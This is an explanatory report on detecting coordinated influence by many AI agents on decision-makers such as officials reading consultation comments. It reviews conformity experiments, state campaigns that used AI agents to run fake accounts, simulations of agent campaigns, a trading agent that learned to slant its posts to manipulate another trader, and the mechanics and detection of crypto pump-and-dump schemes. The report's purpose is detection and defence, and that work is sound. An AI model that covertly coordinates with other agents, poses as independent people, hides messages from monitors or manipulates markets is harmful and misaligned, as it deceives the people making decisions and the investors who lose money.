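# Detecting coordinated influence by many AI agents on human decision-makers

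## What coordinated influence is and why apparent agreement sways people

Coordinated influence is an effort by several people, accounts or programs, acting together, to change what somebody else decides. Much of it is open and ordinary. Trade unions, charities and industry groups ask their members to write to ministers, who know the letters are organised. It becomes a problem when the participants hide their connection, because ten letters from one office then look like ten separate opinions. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made such letters cheap to write and easy to vary, so one person can now pose as many. Outsiders have to detect the connection between the accounts from what they publish and when.

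In a hypothetical example, a government invites public comment on its draft rules, and 10,000 accounts respond over a year. One operator secretly runs 50 of these accounts through AI agents and has no connection to the other 9,950.

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions, such as posting or replying, with little human direction. The operator is the person or organisation that sets a group of agents or accounts to work. The decision-maker is the person whose choice the operator wants to change. Here that is the official who reads the comments, but elsewhere it might be an investor, a manager or a voter. Coordination means acting together towards a shared aim, whether through central direction, communication among the members or following the same instructions. A campaign is a set of coordinated accounts and the messages they publish for one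 aim. An organic account is any account outside the coordinated group that an investigator is looking for, so some of the 9,950 may still be automated or belong to somebody else's campaign.

### Coordination, deception, automation and agreement

People tend to treat evidence of coordination, deception or automation as evidence of the other two, but each can occur alone. A residents' association that emails a template letter to its members, and says so on its website, coordinates without deceiving anyone or automating anything. A lobbyist who comments once, posing as a worried parent, deceives without coordinating. Someone who writes poor English and openly uses an AI tool to draft a comment automates without coordinating or deceiving. And four hundred people under a new flight path may object in the same week, in much the same words, without coordinating, because they read the same newspaper.

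Coordinated accounts don't have to agree with each other. In a September 2026 New York Times investigation, which ChinaTechNews.com republished as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a US security official said that AI agents ran accounts for the Israeli company IntelEye and used them to post both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

So a program that detects machine-written text would flag the commenter with the AI tool and miss an office full of paid humans. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) recommend that platforms and regulators examine where messages come from and whether accounts coordinate, rather than whether the content is true. Platforms and regulators then don't have to judge the truth of each message, but this approach doesn't establish who has done something wrong,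 since the residents' association coordinates too.

### Why independent voices count for more

Suppose the official wants to know whether a draft rule would harm small farms. The official starts at even odds and reckons that any one informed commenter gets such a question right 60% of the time. A comment predicting harm is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the harm is real as if it is not. When *n* commenters judge independently and all predict harm, the factors multiply:

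odds of harm = 1 × 1.5ⁿ

One comment brings the probability to 60%. Ten independent comments bring it to 98%, or odds of about 58 to 1. If one person formed the judgment and posted it through ten accounts, the official should stay at 60%, because the ten comments contain only one judgment. If an operator would have posted the same comments whatever the facts, they are not evidence, and the official should stay at 50%. An official who cannot see any connection between the comments goes to 98% in all three cases.

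Real commenters are never fully independent, because they read the same news and share the same worries. For numerical estimates whose errors all correlate with each other to a degree ρ, the average of *n* estimates is only as reliable as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When the correlation ρ between voices is 0.1, fifty voices provide about as much evidence as eight and a half independent ones, and a crowd of any size provides no more than ten would. At ρ = 1, all fifty count as one. A sensible official already discounts a crowd somewhat, but the operator gains if the official applies only that ordinary discount to a group that should count as a single voice.

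Although a consultation is not a vote, officials read comments partly to learn how many people a rule would affect and how widely an objection is held. Repetition would matter little if they weighed only the arguments, since a sound argument is equally sound from one account or fifty, but it can mislead them when they treat the number of comments as evidence. Schroeder and colleagues make the same point about crowds in general, whose pooled judgment can beat that of experts only if the members judge independently.

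### Experiments with several AI agents

The classic experiment on conformity tested how people respond to other humans, rather than to AI agents. The psychologist Solomon Asch gave people an easy perceptual task after everyone around them had given the same wrong answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports that participants went along with the group in 37% of trials on average.

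*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025), one of the earlier tests with AI agents, separated the effect of the number of voices from that of the amount said. Just over ninety online participants discussed whether self-driving cars should be allowed on the roads and whether violent video games promote violence in the young, with one, three or five agents. Every group saw the same arguments, and only the number of agents who took turns presenting them differed. When the agents opposed the participant's view, three agents moved opinion 0.51 points towards their side on a six-point scale, while a single agent moved it 0.16 points away. Five agents did no better than three, and some participants who faced five moved further away from the agents' position. When the agents agreed with the participant, five strengthened the participant's opinion more than three did.

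Three agents swayed participants more than one agent did on one of the two topics, with no difference on the other. The five-agent group was also about seven years younger than the other two groups, and younger participants shifted more easily, so age confounds the comparison between three and five agents. The basic finding is still worrying because, as Song and colleagues note, anyone can set up several agents on the same data, and the number of agents then has no bearing on whether they are right.

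Tsuchiya and Baba studied questions with correct answers. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and gave each 50 short profiles. Depending on their group, participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. They answered, read advice from a panel of AI advisers with a short explanation from each, and answered again. In the main study, with 260 of the participants, the panel had one, three or five members. The advisers were simple statistical models, and each was right on exactly 35 of the 50 profiles (70%). Before seeing any advice, participants were right on 64% of profiles on average.

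Three advisers beat one on income (73.7% correct against 70.6%) and on dating (68% against 64%), but not on reoffending. Five gave no significant gain over one on any task. Nor did people switch to the majority view significantly more often when the panel was larger. The degree of agreement within the panel mattered far more. For panels of five, these are the shares of cases in which participants who had first disagreed with the majority went over to it:

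| Prediction | All five agree | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

One dissenter reduced how often people switched answers by 29 percentage points on the reoffending task and by 23 on the dating task. On the income task, the drop from 88% to 74% was not statistically significant. A three-to-two split left people hesitant, and their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

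Unanimous panels can lead people to abandon correct answers. When all three advisers on a panel gave the same wrong answer, participants who had started with the right one kept it 21% of the time on income, 42% on reoffending and 32% on dating. When one adviser dissented, those figures rose to 60%, 75% and 65%. One participant who changed their mind wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it".

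These numbers require caution because the study did not assign unanimity at random. The panel was unanimous on profiles where all the models happened to agree, and people may find it easier to see their own mistakes on those profiles. Following a unanimous panel was also often sensible, since its predictions were highly accurate. An operator with fifty accounts exploits the same habit of following agreement without supplying the same evidence that the shared answer is right. In a second study, with the remaining 88 participants, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the advisers photographs, names and a conversational tone, and found no significant change in accuracy or switching.

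Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, placed an agent in the audience. In a text chat, one AI agent argued for healthier eating while another, named Yuu, responded alongside the human participant. The 480 participants fell into four equal groups:

- no Yuu, only the persuading agent
- a Yuu that objected at first and came round in the third of five turns
- the same Yuu, after a friendly chat with the participant
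- a Yuu that had the friendly chat and never came round

Participants' acceptance jumped in the same turn that Yuu gave way. Part of that jump was recovery, because while Yuu was still objecting, participants had been less receptive than people who faced the persuader alone. By the end, neither group with a persuaded Yuu had changed its attitude significantly more than the group with no Yuu. An unconvinced Yuu reduced the change by 0.36 points on a five-point scale compared with having no Yuu. The friendly chat made a persuaded Yuu 0.43 points more effective.

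Together with the results from five-member panels that included dissenters, this suggests that a lone objector can reduce people's agreement with the majority more than one more supporter increases it. The laboratory results are therefore a poor guide to a consultation with 10,000 accounts, where somebody almost always objects. They apply better to a manager who asks a question in a small forum and gets five replies, all from one operator. The experiments may also understate the danger because participants knew they were talking to AI, whereas an official reading consultation comments believes they come from citizens. Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier work in which people conformed less to robots and avatars than to humans on simple perceptual tasks.

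### What investigators have seen so far

Most documented uses of AI in influence campaigns are fairly modest. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) describes Iranian state propagandists who used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used it to produce articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers a Russian and an Iranian operation that used false-front journalists and a think tank.

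The campaigns in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* were more automated. US officials and security researchers told The New York Times that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents on freely downloadable Chinese models. With minimal human involvement, hundreds of these agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts and coordinated the messages. Iran's accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, tagged journalists and politicians in their comments, and drew nearly 80,000 followers. The same sources called the campaigns crude.

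IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, denied to the Times that the company runs influence campaigns. He said it had been testing, for defensive research, how people could misuse poorly safeguarded models. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), Sellek said the company bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked and the agents' comments did little to raise engagement.

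Researchers have a name for the more advanced thing these campaigns might become. In *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

1. The agents keep lasting identities and memory.
2. They coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's responses.
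4. They need very little human oversight.
5. They can work across several platforms.

In October 2026, a few weeks after the Times story, a different team with the same first author reported "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*). This is compatible with the September reports, which apply a different standard. The October paper describes four levels of AI-enabled influence. At the first, people use a model to write, translate or vary their messages. The second involves synthetic personas, many accounts with distinct identities that remain largely under human direction. At the third, agents respond to engagement, change their messages or targets and coordinate across accounts with less supervision. At the fourth, which the paper treats as speculative,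 agents also revise their own intermediate goals and redistribute the work among themselves.

The September campaigns went well beyond assisted writing but fell short of a full swarm. Agents handled every stage from opening accounts to posting, but the Times story gives no example of agents changing their plans in response to results. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, wrote in August of automated systems that can "adapt" content with minimal human intervention, but gave no details of the Iranian and Israeli campaigns it had identified. So agents can have run whole campaigns without anyone having clearly shown a full swarm at work on a large scale. The October paper predicts that mixed teams of humans and AI will come first.

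They also warn against confusing coordination with autonomy. This helps with detection because fifty accounts carrying out one plan can resemble each other whether a person or a program made it.

It is much less certain that such campaigns change minds than that they exist. Schroeder and colleagues note in *Science* that when human staff at Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI removes limits of cost and speed that held such operations back, but this is a forecast. Iran's 80,000 followers measure reach at best, and DiResta leaves open the question of the effect on public opinion.

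### How to read a detector's results

Detectors of coordinated accounts generally look for behaviour so similar that the accounts are unlikely to be acting independently. A signal is any such similarity that appears more often among coordinated accounts than among independent ones.

A null model describes how accounts would behave if they were independent. Suppose the government held 200 consultations in a year, and two accounts each commented on 20 of them. The crudest null model lets each account pick its 20 at random. They would then share 20 × 20 / 200 = 2 consultations on average. If the real accounts share eight, the p-value is the probability of an overlap of eight or more under the null model, which is about 0.00014, or one in 7,000.

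That figure is the chance of so large an overlap if the two accounts are independent, not the chance that they are independent. It also depends entirely on the null model. Two beekeepers who comment on everything to do with pesticides will share many consultations without ever having met, and a model that ignores common interests will make their overlap look coordinated. Chance overlaps also become more numerous as more accounts are compared. Ten thousand accounts form almost 50 million pairs, and if all of them were as active as these two, about 7,000 pairs would share eight or more consultations by luck.

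The base rate is the share of all accounts that are coordinated, here 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. Accuracy is worthless at this base rate because a program that cleared every account would be right 99.5% of the time. Researchers therefore report precision and recall. Suppose a detector flags 80 accounts and 40 of them belong to the operator. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are coordinated, is 40/80, or 50%. Its recall, the share of coordinated accounts that it flags, is 40/50, or 80%. The other 40 flagged accounts are false positives, meaning organic accounts that were wrongly flagged. Flagging more accounts usually raises recall but lowers precision. Catching the operator's last ten accounts might mean flagging several hundred more organic ones.

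Many detectors only give each account a score and leave the user to choose the score above which an account counts as suspicious. Researchers often evaluate these detectors by their AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen coordinated account scores higher than a randomly chosen organic one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Even with an AUC of 0.9, each of the operator's accounts in the consultation example would rank below 995 organic ones on average.

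## How groups of AI agents come to act together

The operator in the consultation example has three ways to get 50 agents to argue the same case. A central program could direct what each agent posts. The agents could agree on a plan in private. Or the operator could give every agent the same goal or instructions and have them work without contact with each other. Operators can also combine these methods, for example by having a central program set the theme and letting the agents work out the details.

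The official sees what each account wrote, when, and in which consultations. Most direct evidence of a plan stays with the operator:

| How the agents coordinate | What an outsider might see | What the operator holds |
|---|---|---|
| One controller directs them | Accounts that take up a new theme together, or divide the consultations between them | The controller's orders and the progress reports it receives |
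| They confer | Accounts that change emphasis at the same time or promote each other's posts | The discussion and the agreed plan |
| Each follows the same instructions | Recurring arguments, shared sources, similar posting schedules | The instructions and timer settings, but no messages between agents |

If the operator rents a model over the internet, the company that hosts it receives the agents' prompts and could read the orders, the discussion or the shared instructions. No outside company receives the prompts when the operator downloads a model and runs it on private hardware. The Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns that came to light in September 2026 used downloadable models, so the models' developers may have seen none of the activity. The website where the agents post has their accounts' login times and internet addresses, but outsiders rarely get this data.

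### Central control and shared instructions

In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a simulated social network in which a hidden manager program directs a campaign. The manager receives summaries of the campaign's progress and sends private guidance to the agents that run the public accounts. It cannot post, so its guidance takes effect only when an agent acts on it in public. Outsiders can see that action but not the guidance that prompted it.

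Central control may make a campaign easier to spot. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared malicious agents that took commands from a leader with ones that acted independently, in simulations that included a misinformation campaign. The agents with a leader behaved more and more alike, while the independent agents varied more in their behavior and did more harm. Many agents that each acted rarely also outperformed a single very active one. If these results hold outside the simulations, an operator has good reason to run many rarely active accounts and give them few orders.

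Agents with shared instructions have already run on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers gave all their agents the same instruction file, with a seven-step routine that began with checking notifications and replying to comments. A timer normally started a session every 20 minutes, and each agent completed about 400 sessions in a week. An outsider might notice this regular timing without seeing the file.

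According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), operators on Moltbook use text files to set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some probably leave the agent more freedom than others. The clearest proof that a group of accounts shares a purpose could therefore be a text file on an operator's computer.

### An experiment with ten campaign agents

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much agents gain from knowing about each other and from conferring. The study simulated a social network of 50 accounts, all run by the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten agents campaigned for a political candidate and promoted a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Half of these 40 leaned towards the campaign's politics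 and half leaned against. Over 50 rounds, each agent saw a feed of recommended posts and could write, reply, re-share or stay silent.

The campaign agents worked in one of three settings:

- **Common goal:** they knew the aim but not who else was pursuing it.
- **Known teammates:** they also had the names of the other nine.
- **Collective decisions:** they had the names and, every five rounds, reviewed their results in a private channel. Each made three recommendations, and a separate coordinating agent ranked them and sent back the top five.

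The October 2025 paper reported three runs of each setting. Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version under the same title, with ten runs of each, and the table below gives its averages. An account links to another by commenting on or re-sharing its posts, and network density is the share of possible links within a group that actually exist. Text similarity measures how close posts are in meaning, and co-retweet similarity measures how much two accounts re-share the same posts. For both, a value of 1 is a perfect match.

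| Measure | Common goal | Known teammates | Collective decisions | Organic accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of re-shares going to campaign accounts | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.25–0.32 |
| Network density within the group | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Text similarity | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Co-retweet similarity | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The campaign figures from the original three runs are all within 0.03 of these. For instance, re-shares within the group came to 0.82, 0.96 and 0.94.

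A common goal alone produced most of the similarity among the agents. Each campaign agent's nine teammates made up 18% of the other accounts but received 83% of its re-shares, even when it did not know who they were. The agents presumably found each other through their posts, since they all praised the same candidate under the same hashtag. Co-retweet similarity was 0.11 among organic accounts and 0.27 among agents with only a common goal, which is two-thirds of the way to the 0.35 among agents that conferred.

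### Why names worked almost as well as discussion

Agents that knew who their teammates were could already follow the campaign in the public feed. One said it wanted to re-share a post because the post had "already gained engagement from several teammates". Orlando and colleagues describe this as a light form of social learning, in which agents copy what has worked for their peers. In the private discussions, agents mostly recommended the same things, such as boosting successful posts, keeping the message consistent and promoting each other.

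Some measures also had little room to increase. Teammates already received 96% of re-shares, so discussion could hardly raise that figure. Discussion did have some effect on text similarity and the choice of posts to re-share, where there was more room.

In the known-teammates setting, the prompt instructed the agents to "actively coordinate" with the named accounts and told them that coordination was "not optional". This prompt is printed in the paper's appendix, yet according to the paper, the settings differed only in the information available to the agents, and the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordinating. The experiment therefore did not isolate the effect of knowing the names. The University of Southern California, where several of the researchers work, announced the results under a headline about campaigns "without human direction" (Ballon, 2026, *USC Study Finds AI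 Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*). That is true of the individual posts, which no human chose, but humans set the goal and instructed the agents to work together.

### What small runs cannot show

Three runs per setting are too few to establish that a small difference is real. Even if all three values in one setting exceeded all three in another, a standard rank test would give a p-value of 0.1, because chance alone would separate the two settings this completely, in either direction, one time in ten. For this reason, the October paper did not test the differences in density. It did report significant differences in text and co-retweet similarity, but those tests compared pairs of posts or agents rather than whole runs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and each agent belongs to nine of them, so the pairs are far from independent.

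Ten runs make the averages more reliable, but the study has other limitations. The organic baseline comes from simulated users, half of whom opposed the campaign's politics. Real supporters of one candidate would probably resemble each other more than these users do, and they are the people a detector is most likely to confuse with a campaign. The campaign also made up 20% of the accounts, compared with 0.5% in the consultation example. Nobody moderated the network or told the agents to avoid detection. All the main results come from one model, and smaller models often struggled to write posts that fitted the context.

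Density is a particularly poor guide to larger networks. Orlando and colleagues also simulated 500 agents, 100 of them in the campaign, for 300 rounds. Each agent had a 4% chance of acting in any round, so it acted about 12 times in all and could link to only a few of its 99 teammates. Density within the campaign fell to between 0.03 and 0.05. Text similarity stayed at 0.86 to 0.91 and co-retweet similarity at 0.28 to 0.40, so similarity between accounts fell much less with scale than density did.

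### Campaigns aimed at simulated people

Two other simulations from 2026 measured changes in opinion, but only among simulated people. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to play 200 people, based on the profiles of Reddit users, and added 80 agents that argued against the majority view for 50 rounds. Each of these agents had a fixed position, so they did not need to discuss the campaign with each other.

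The effect depended heavily on the topic. Compared with runs without the agents, opposition to capitalism rose from 2% to 35% of the simulated people, opposition to abortion from 7.5% to 20%, and support for Brexit from 8% to 29.5%. Opposition to feminism rose only from zero to 0.5%. He and colleagues suggest that opinion shifted less on feminism because there was a strong consensus in its favour, and more on capitalism because the consensus was weak. Their figures don't fit this explanation well, since 89% of the simulated people favoured capitalism in the runs without agents and only 80% favoured feminism.

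On abortion, the team also varied the number of agents. Five or 20 agents had no detectable effect, but 40 did. In a separate test with 50 simulated people, however, a single agent raised opposition from 10% to 43% when everyone saw its posts. A campaign's reach may therefore matter more than its number of accounts.

Some of the shift outlasted the campaign. When the team removed 80 agents after round 10, opposition ended about one percentage point higher than it did without them. When the team removed them after round 30, it ended 5.5 points higher. If real opinion behaved like this, an investigator who examined only active accounts could miss a campaign that had already succeeded and ended.

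In the *IO Factory* experiments, Olejnik and colleagues put 1,000 campaign agents among 10,000 simulated people. They ran each campaign 13 times and compared every run with a matching one that had no campaign agents or manager. Each simulated person had an opinion score from 0 to 10. When a person encountered a post, a language model judged it and the simulator changed the score by

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

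Here *p* is the judged persuasiveness of the post, *τ* is the person's trust in its source, *u* is how readily that person's score changes, and *r* is a discount for seeing the same post again. The rate *λ* sets how fast this opinion can move, *d* is the direction of the post, and *γ* is the judge's confidence.

The campaigns raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. All three changes were statistically significant, but the formula largely guarantees some change whenever people see relevant posts that support the campaign's position. Olejnik and colleagues state that the results do not estimate real-world persuasion. The simulator may be more useful for testing detectors, because it records the manager's hidden guidance alongside the public posts, so researchers can check a detector's findings against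 that guidance.

### A trading agent that learned to slant its posts

The campaign agents in these studies pushed a view because they were instructed to. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, tested whether an agent would learn to manipulate others without being instructed to. The concern was an accidental version of the pump-and-dump, a fraud in which organisers buy an asset, drive up its price by getting others to buy, and sell to them.

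Byrd's agent learned by trial and error, and its only reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio. About every 30 seconds, it chose how many shares to buy or sell and a number from −1 to 1 that set the mood of a social media post. A small language model then wrote the post. A second automated trader read a sample of posts about once a minute and traded based on their overall mood. Both agents traded in a simulated market that replayed real Nasdaq orders for nine securities.

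The agent made an average of $533 per simulated day when it could not post and $803, about 50% more, when its posts reached the other trader, whose losses grew by 14%. The agent's profits rose for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the agent had learned to slant its posts so that the other trader moved the price in the agent's favour, although the agent had no information about what its two outputs meant.

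This evidence is only suggestive. Results varied widely between runs, Byrd gives no significance test, and the comparison used the same hour of trading the agent had trained on. The other trader followed a fixed rule, so it could not learn to discount the posts. Byrd says only that the agent "potentially" carried out a pump-and-dump. Byrd returned to the subject in a conference paper, *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (2025).

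Agents with the same reward might each discover the same trick. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that autonomous trading algorithms in simulated markets found ways to collude and manipulate prices for their own profit. An investigator who searched the algorithms' instructions for an order to collude might find only an order to make money.

### Why detectors cannot rely on intercepted messages

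Reading the agents' messages would be the most direct way to prove that they had a plan, and auditors inside a company can sometimes do this. *Colosseum* (2026), a system for auditing collusion in teams of AI agents, scores what the agents do and has a language model read their conversations. The official in the consultation example can't see the agents' conversations, and neither can a researcher who collects public posts.

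Access to private channels would not solve the problem either. If the operator gave all 50 agents the same instructions, there may be no messages between them to intercept. Agents that do communicate could also hide their meaning in innocent-looking text. In the experiment with ten campaign agents, a common goal had already made the agents resemble one another, and their private discussions added fairly little to that resemblance.

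A detector for outsiders therefore has to rely on public behaviour. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) describes a simulated market in which agents with assigned roles launched an asset, promoted it and sold out. An automatic gate intervened most strongly on the events it had marked as possible pump-and-dumps, even though it did not monitor the agents' messages. But it let most of the events it had categorised go ahead, so working without the messages has a drawback. Similar behaviour is also weaker evidence of coordination than an intercepted instruction, because independent agents built on the same model can also behave alike.

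## How pump-and-dump groups work and how pumps are detected

Pump-and-dump groups drive up the price of an asset so they can sell it to latecomers. The fraud is as old as the stock market, but many groups now practise it on cryptocurrencies. Unlike most other campaigns, these leave a public record of both the plan and its execution. The organisers give orders on Telegram and Discord, often in groups that anyone can join, and some exchanges publish every trade with its exact time. Researchers can therefore see how the market moved in the seconds after an order went out.

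La Morgia, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *The Doge of Wall Street*, followed more than 100 pump-and-dump groups between July 2017 and January 2021. In the message histories of 20 of them, they found 902 pumps of 378 coins. Most of the coins were obscure. More than half of those with usable data had traded less than $10,000 in the 24 hours before the pump, so even a small group could move their price.

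### One pump from start to finish

At first, only the organisers know which coin they have chosen. They buy it in advance, slowly if they can, because a sudden rise in price or volume would reveal the target and ruin the pump. If the coin trades too little for that, they may buy it seconds before they announce its name. Members resent this because the price has already risen by the time they can buy. Some organisers avoid the problem by buying on a different exchange from the one they have named.

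A few days or hours before a pump, the organisers announce the exchange and the exact starting time, but not the coin. They then count down with reminders, which go from one a day to one every few hours, and then to one every few minutes, according to *Sequence-Based Target Coin Prediction for Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump* (2022). Members move money to the exchange and read the rules. Xu and Livshits (2018), in *The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme*, report that members are typically told to buy fast, promote the coin to outsiders, hold it for several minutes so that outsiders have time to join in, and sell in pieces. Just before the start, the organisers close the group's discussion rooms so that nobody can spread panic.

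At the set time, the organizers post the coin's name, usually as a distorted image that people can read more easily than trading programs can. In many groups, higher-ranking members see it earlier. Big Pump Signal, the largest group that La Morgia and colleagues followed, had more than 200,000 Telegram members at its peak and ranked them by how many people they had recruited. Five recruits earned a member a one-second head start, 40 earned four seconds and 250 earned ten. Other groups sold a VIP rank for 0.01 to 0.1 bitcoin, or about $310 to $3,100 at January 2021 prices. In some groups, VIPs learn the name minutes or hours early, and their purchases can push up the price before the official start.

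A Big Pump Signal operation on a coin named OAX shows the advantage of higher rank in the group. La Morgia and colleagues plotted its first 30 seconds, and for more than half of that time almost nobody traded. Members then bought about 65 bitcoins' worth in the 19th second, which the researchers attribute to VIPs, and 26 bitcoins' worth in the 21st, which they attribute to ordinary members. Sales worth almost 10 bitcoins also went through in the 19th second, too soon for outsiders to have reacted. One was a sale of more than 4 bitcoins at a price 41% above the starting level, which the researchers believe the organisers had set up in advance.

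Once members have bought, they need somebody to sell to. Within seconds they start posting about the rising price on Twitter and in the coin's forums, without mentioning the pump. Some spread false news, such as a claim that Goldman Sachs had begun to offer the coin. Programs that trade on price differences between exchanges also raise the price on other exchanges, and websites add the coin to their lists of top gainers. An outsider sees a rising price and many enthusiastic posts, but can't tell that one group started both.

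| Stage | Who knows the coin | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | The organisers | Purchases of a coin that few people trade |
| Announcement and countdown | The organisers and, in some groups, VIPs | Messages that give a time and an exchange |
| Release of the name | Members, in order of rank | A message with the name, then a burst of hurried buying |
| Recruitment of outsiders | Everyone, but outsiders don't know about the pump | Posts promoting the coin, and price rises on other exchanges |
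| Sale | Everyone | A fall in price, after which trading dries up |

### Who makes money

The organisers are most likely to profit because they buy before anyone else and can sell while others rush to buy. Ordinary members know they are taking part in a fraud and hope to sell to slower buyers.

Members of pump groups have very little time to buy and sell at a profit. On 14 November 2018, at least four Telegram channels pumped a dormant coin called BVB. The fastest channel posted the name at 19:30:04, and somebody bought within a second. The price peaked after 18 seconds, at about three times its starting level. The slowest channel posted the name at 19:30:23, when the price was already at its peak, so nobody who relied on that channel could have made money. Three and a half minutes after the start, the price had fallen below its starting level.

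The largest of these channels had 12,333 members and its announcement got 1,376 views, yet Xu and Livshits counted only 322 trades. A channel's membership is therefore a poor guide to how many people follow its instructions. New members keep joining partly because organisers report results selectively. Their reviews of a pump usually give only the starting price and the peak, mentioning the trading volume or the length of the pump only when these look impressive.

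The organisers' early purchases can sometimes give the target away. Xu and Livshits trained a model to predict, from market movements before a pump, which coin on an exchange the organisers would choose, and it reached an AUC above 0.9. But Karbalaii (2025), in *Microstructure and Manipulation*, examined minute-by-minute data on 485 suspected pumps on the exchange Poloniex and found that in 31% of them, nobody had traded the coin during the four days before the pump. A detector watching those markets would have had nothing to find in advance.

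Karbalaii counts all the earlier trading as accumulation by insiders, although some of it may have come from ordinary traders. On that assumption, insiders made a median return of between 92% and 127%, depending on the prices at which they bought and sold. The median profit was apparently only about $20, so organisers would have to run a great many pumps this small to earn much.

### A detector that looks for hurry

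From price alone, a pump can look much like the market's reaction to good news. La Morgia and colleagues built a detector that looks for buyers in a hurry. A careful buyer places a limit order, which sets the highest price they will pay. A hurried buyer places a market order, which takes the cheapest offers available, whatever the price, until the order is filled. Suppose sellers are offering 100 coins at $1.00, 100 at $1.05 and 100 at $1.10. A market order for 250 coins buys all the coins at $1.00 and $1.05 and 50 at $1.10, all at the same instant.

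The researchers used data from Binance, a large exchange that publishes its trades but not the type of order behind them. Their detector therefore has to infer which orders were urgent:

1. It combines purchases from the same millisecond into one "rush order", on the assumption that a single market order produced them. This misses any market order small enough for the cheapest offer to fill.
2. It cuts the trading record into chunks of 25 seconds and measures the rush orders, the number and volume of all trades, and the price in each chunk.
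3. It calculates moving averages and standard deviations of these measurements over a seven-hour window. A faster version uses 5-second chunks and a 35-minute window.
4. A classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples, decides whether a pump has started. The main version is a random forest, which takes a vote among 200 decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers.
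5. After an alarm, the detector pauses for 30 minutes so that it does not report the same pump twice.

The standard deviation shows how unevenly the rush orders arrive. Seven hours contain 1,008 chunks of 25 seconds. If buyers place 10 bitcoins' worth of rush orders in one chunk and none in the rest, the average is 10/1,008, or about 0.01 bitcoins per chunk, and the standard deviation is about 10/√1,008, or 0.31. If they spread the same purchases evenly across all the chunks, the average stays the same but the standard deviation falls to zero.

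To train and test the detector, the researchers used 317 pumps on Binance that organisers had announced in their groups. For each pump, they used data from the day before, the day itself and the day after. They divided the data into five parts and tested the detector on each part after training it on the other four. They also tested an older detector that Kamps and Kleinberg published in 2018, which raises an alarm when the price and trading volume in an hour both exceed thresholds based on the coin's recent history.

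| Detector | Length of chunk | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with rush orders | 25 seconds | 98.2% | 91.2% |
| Random forest with rush orders | 5 seconds | 94.6% | 72.9% |
| Price and volume, strictest setting | 1 hour | 52.1% | 78.8% |
| Price and volume, loosest setting | 1 hour | 15.9% | 95.3% |

The 5-second version missed more than a quarter of the pumps, presumably because fewer members had bought by then. AdaBoost, a different classifier that trains its trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes, raised recall at 5 seconds to 79.2% but lowered precision to 90.0%.

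The comparison with the older detector exaggerates the value of rush orders. That detector used hourly data and had no confirmed pumps to learn from, so finer data and better training explain some of the gap. A simpler experiment gives clearer evidence. The researchers used only a single threshold on the standard deviation of rush orders, which gave a precision of 81% and a recall of 91%, with very similar results on pumps not used to choose the threshold. The standard deviation of rush orders was also the most important feature in the random forest, with an importance score of 0.251 against 0.013 for the standard deviation of the price.

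Hurried buying distinguishes pumps from most other price rises, because members of a pump have to race each other. Small coins often jump in price, but somebody who buys after good news can usually wait for a reasonable offer. Members of a pump can't, because the others are driving up the price every second. Hurried buying does not prove that there is an organiser, however, since enthusiastic crowds such as the one behind Dogecoin's surge in 2021 also place rush orders.

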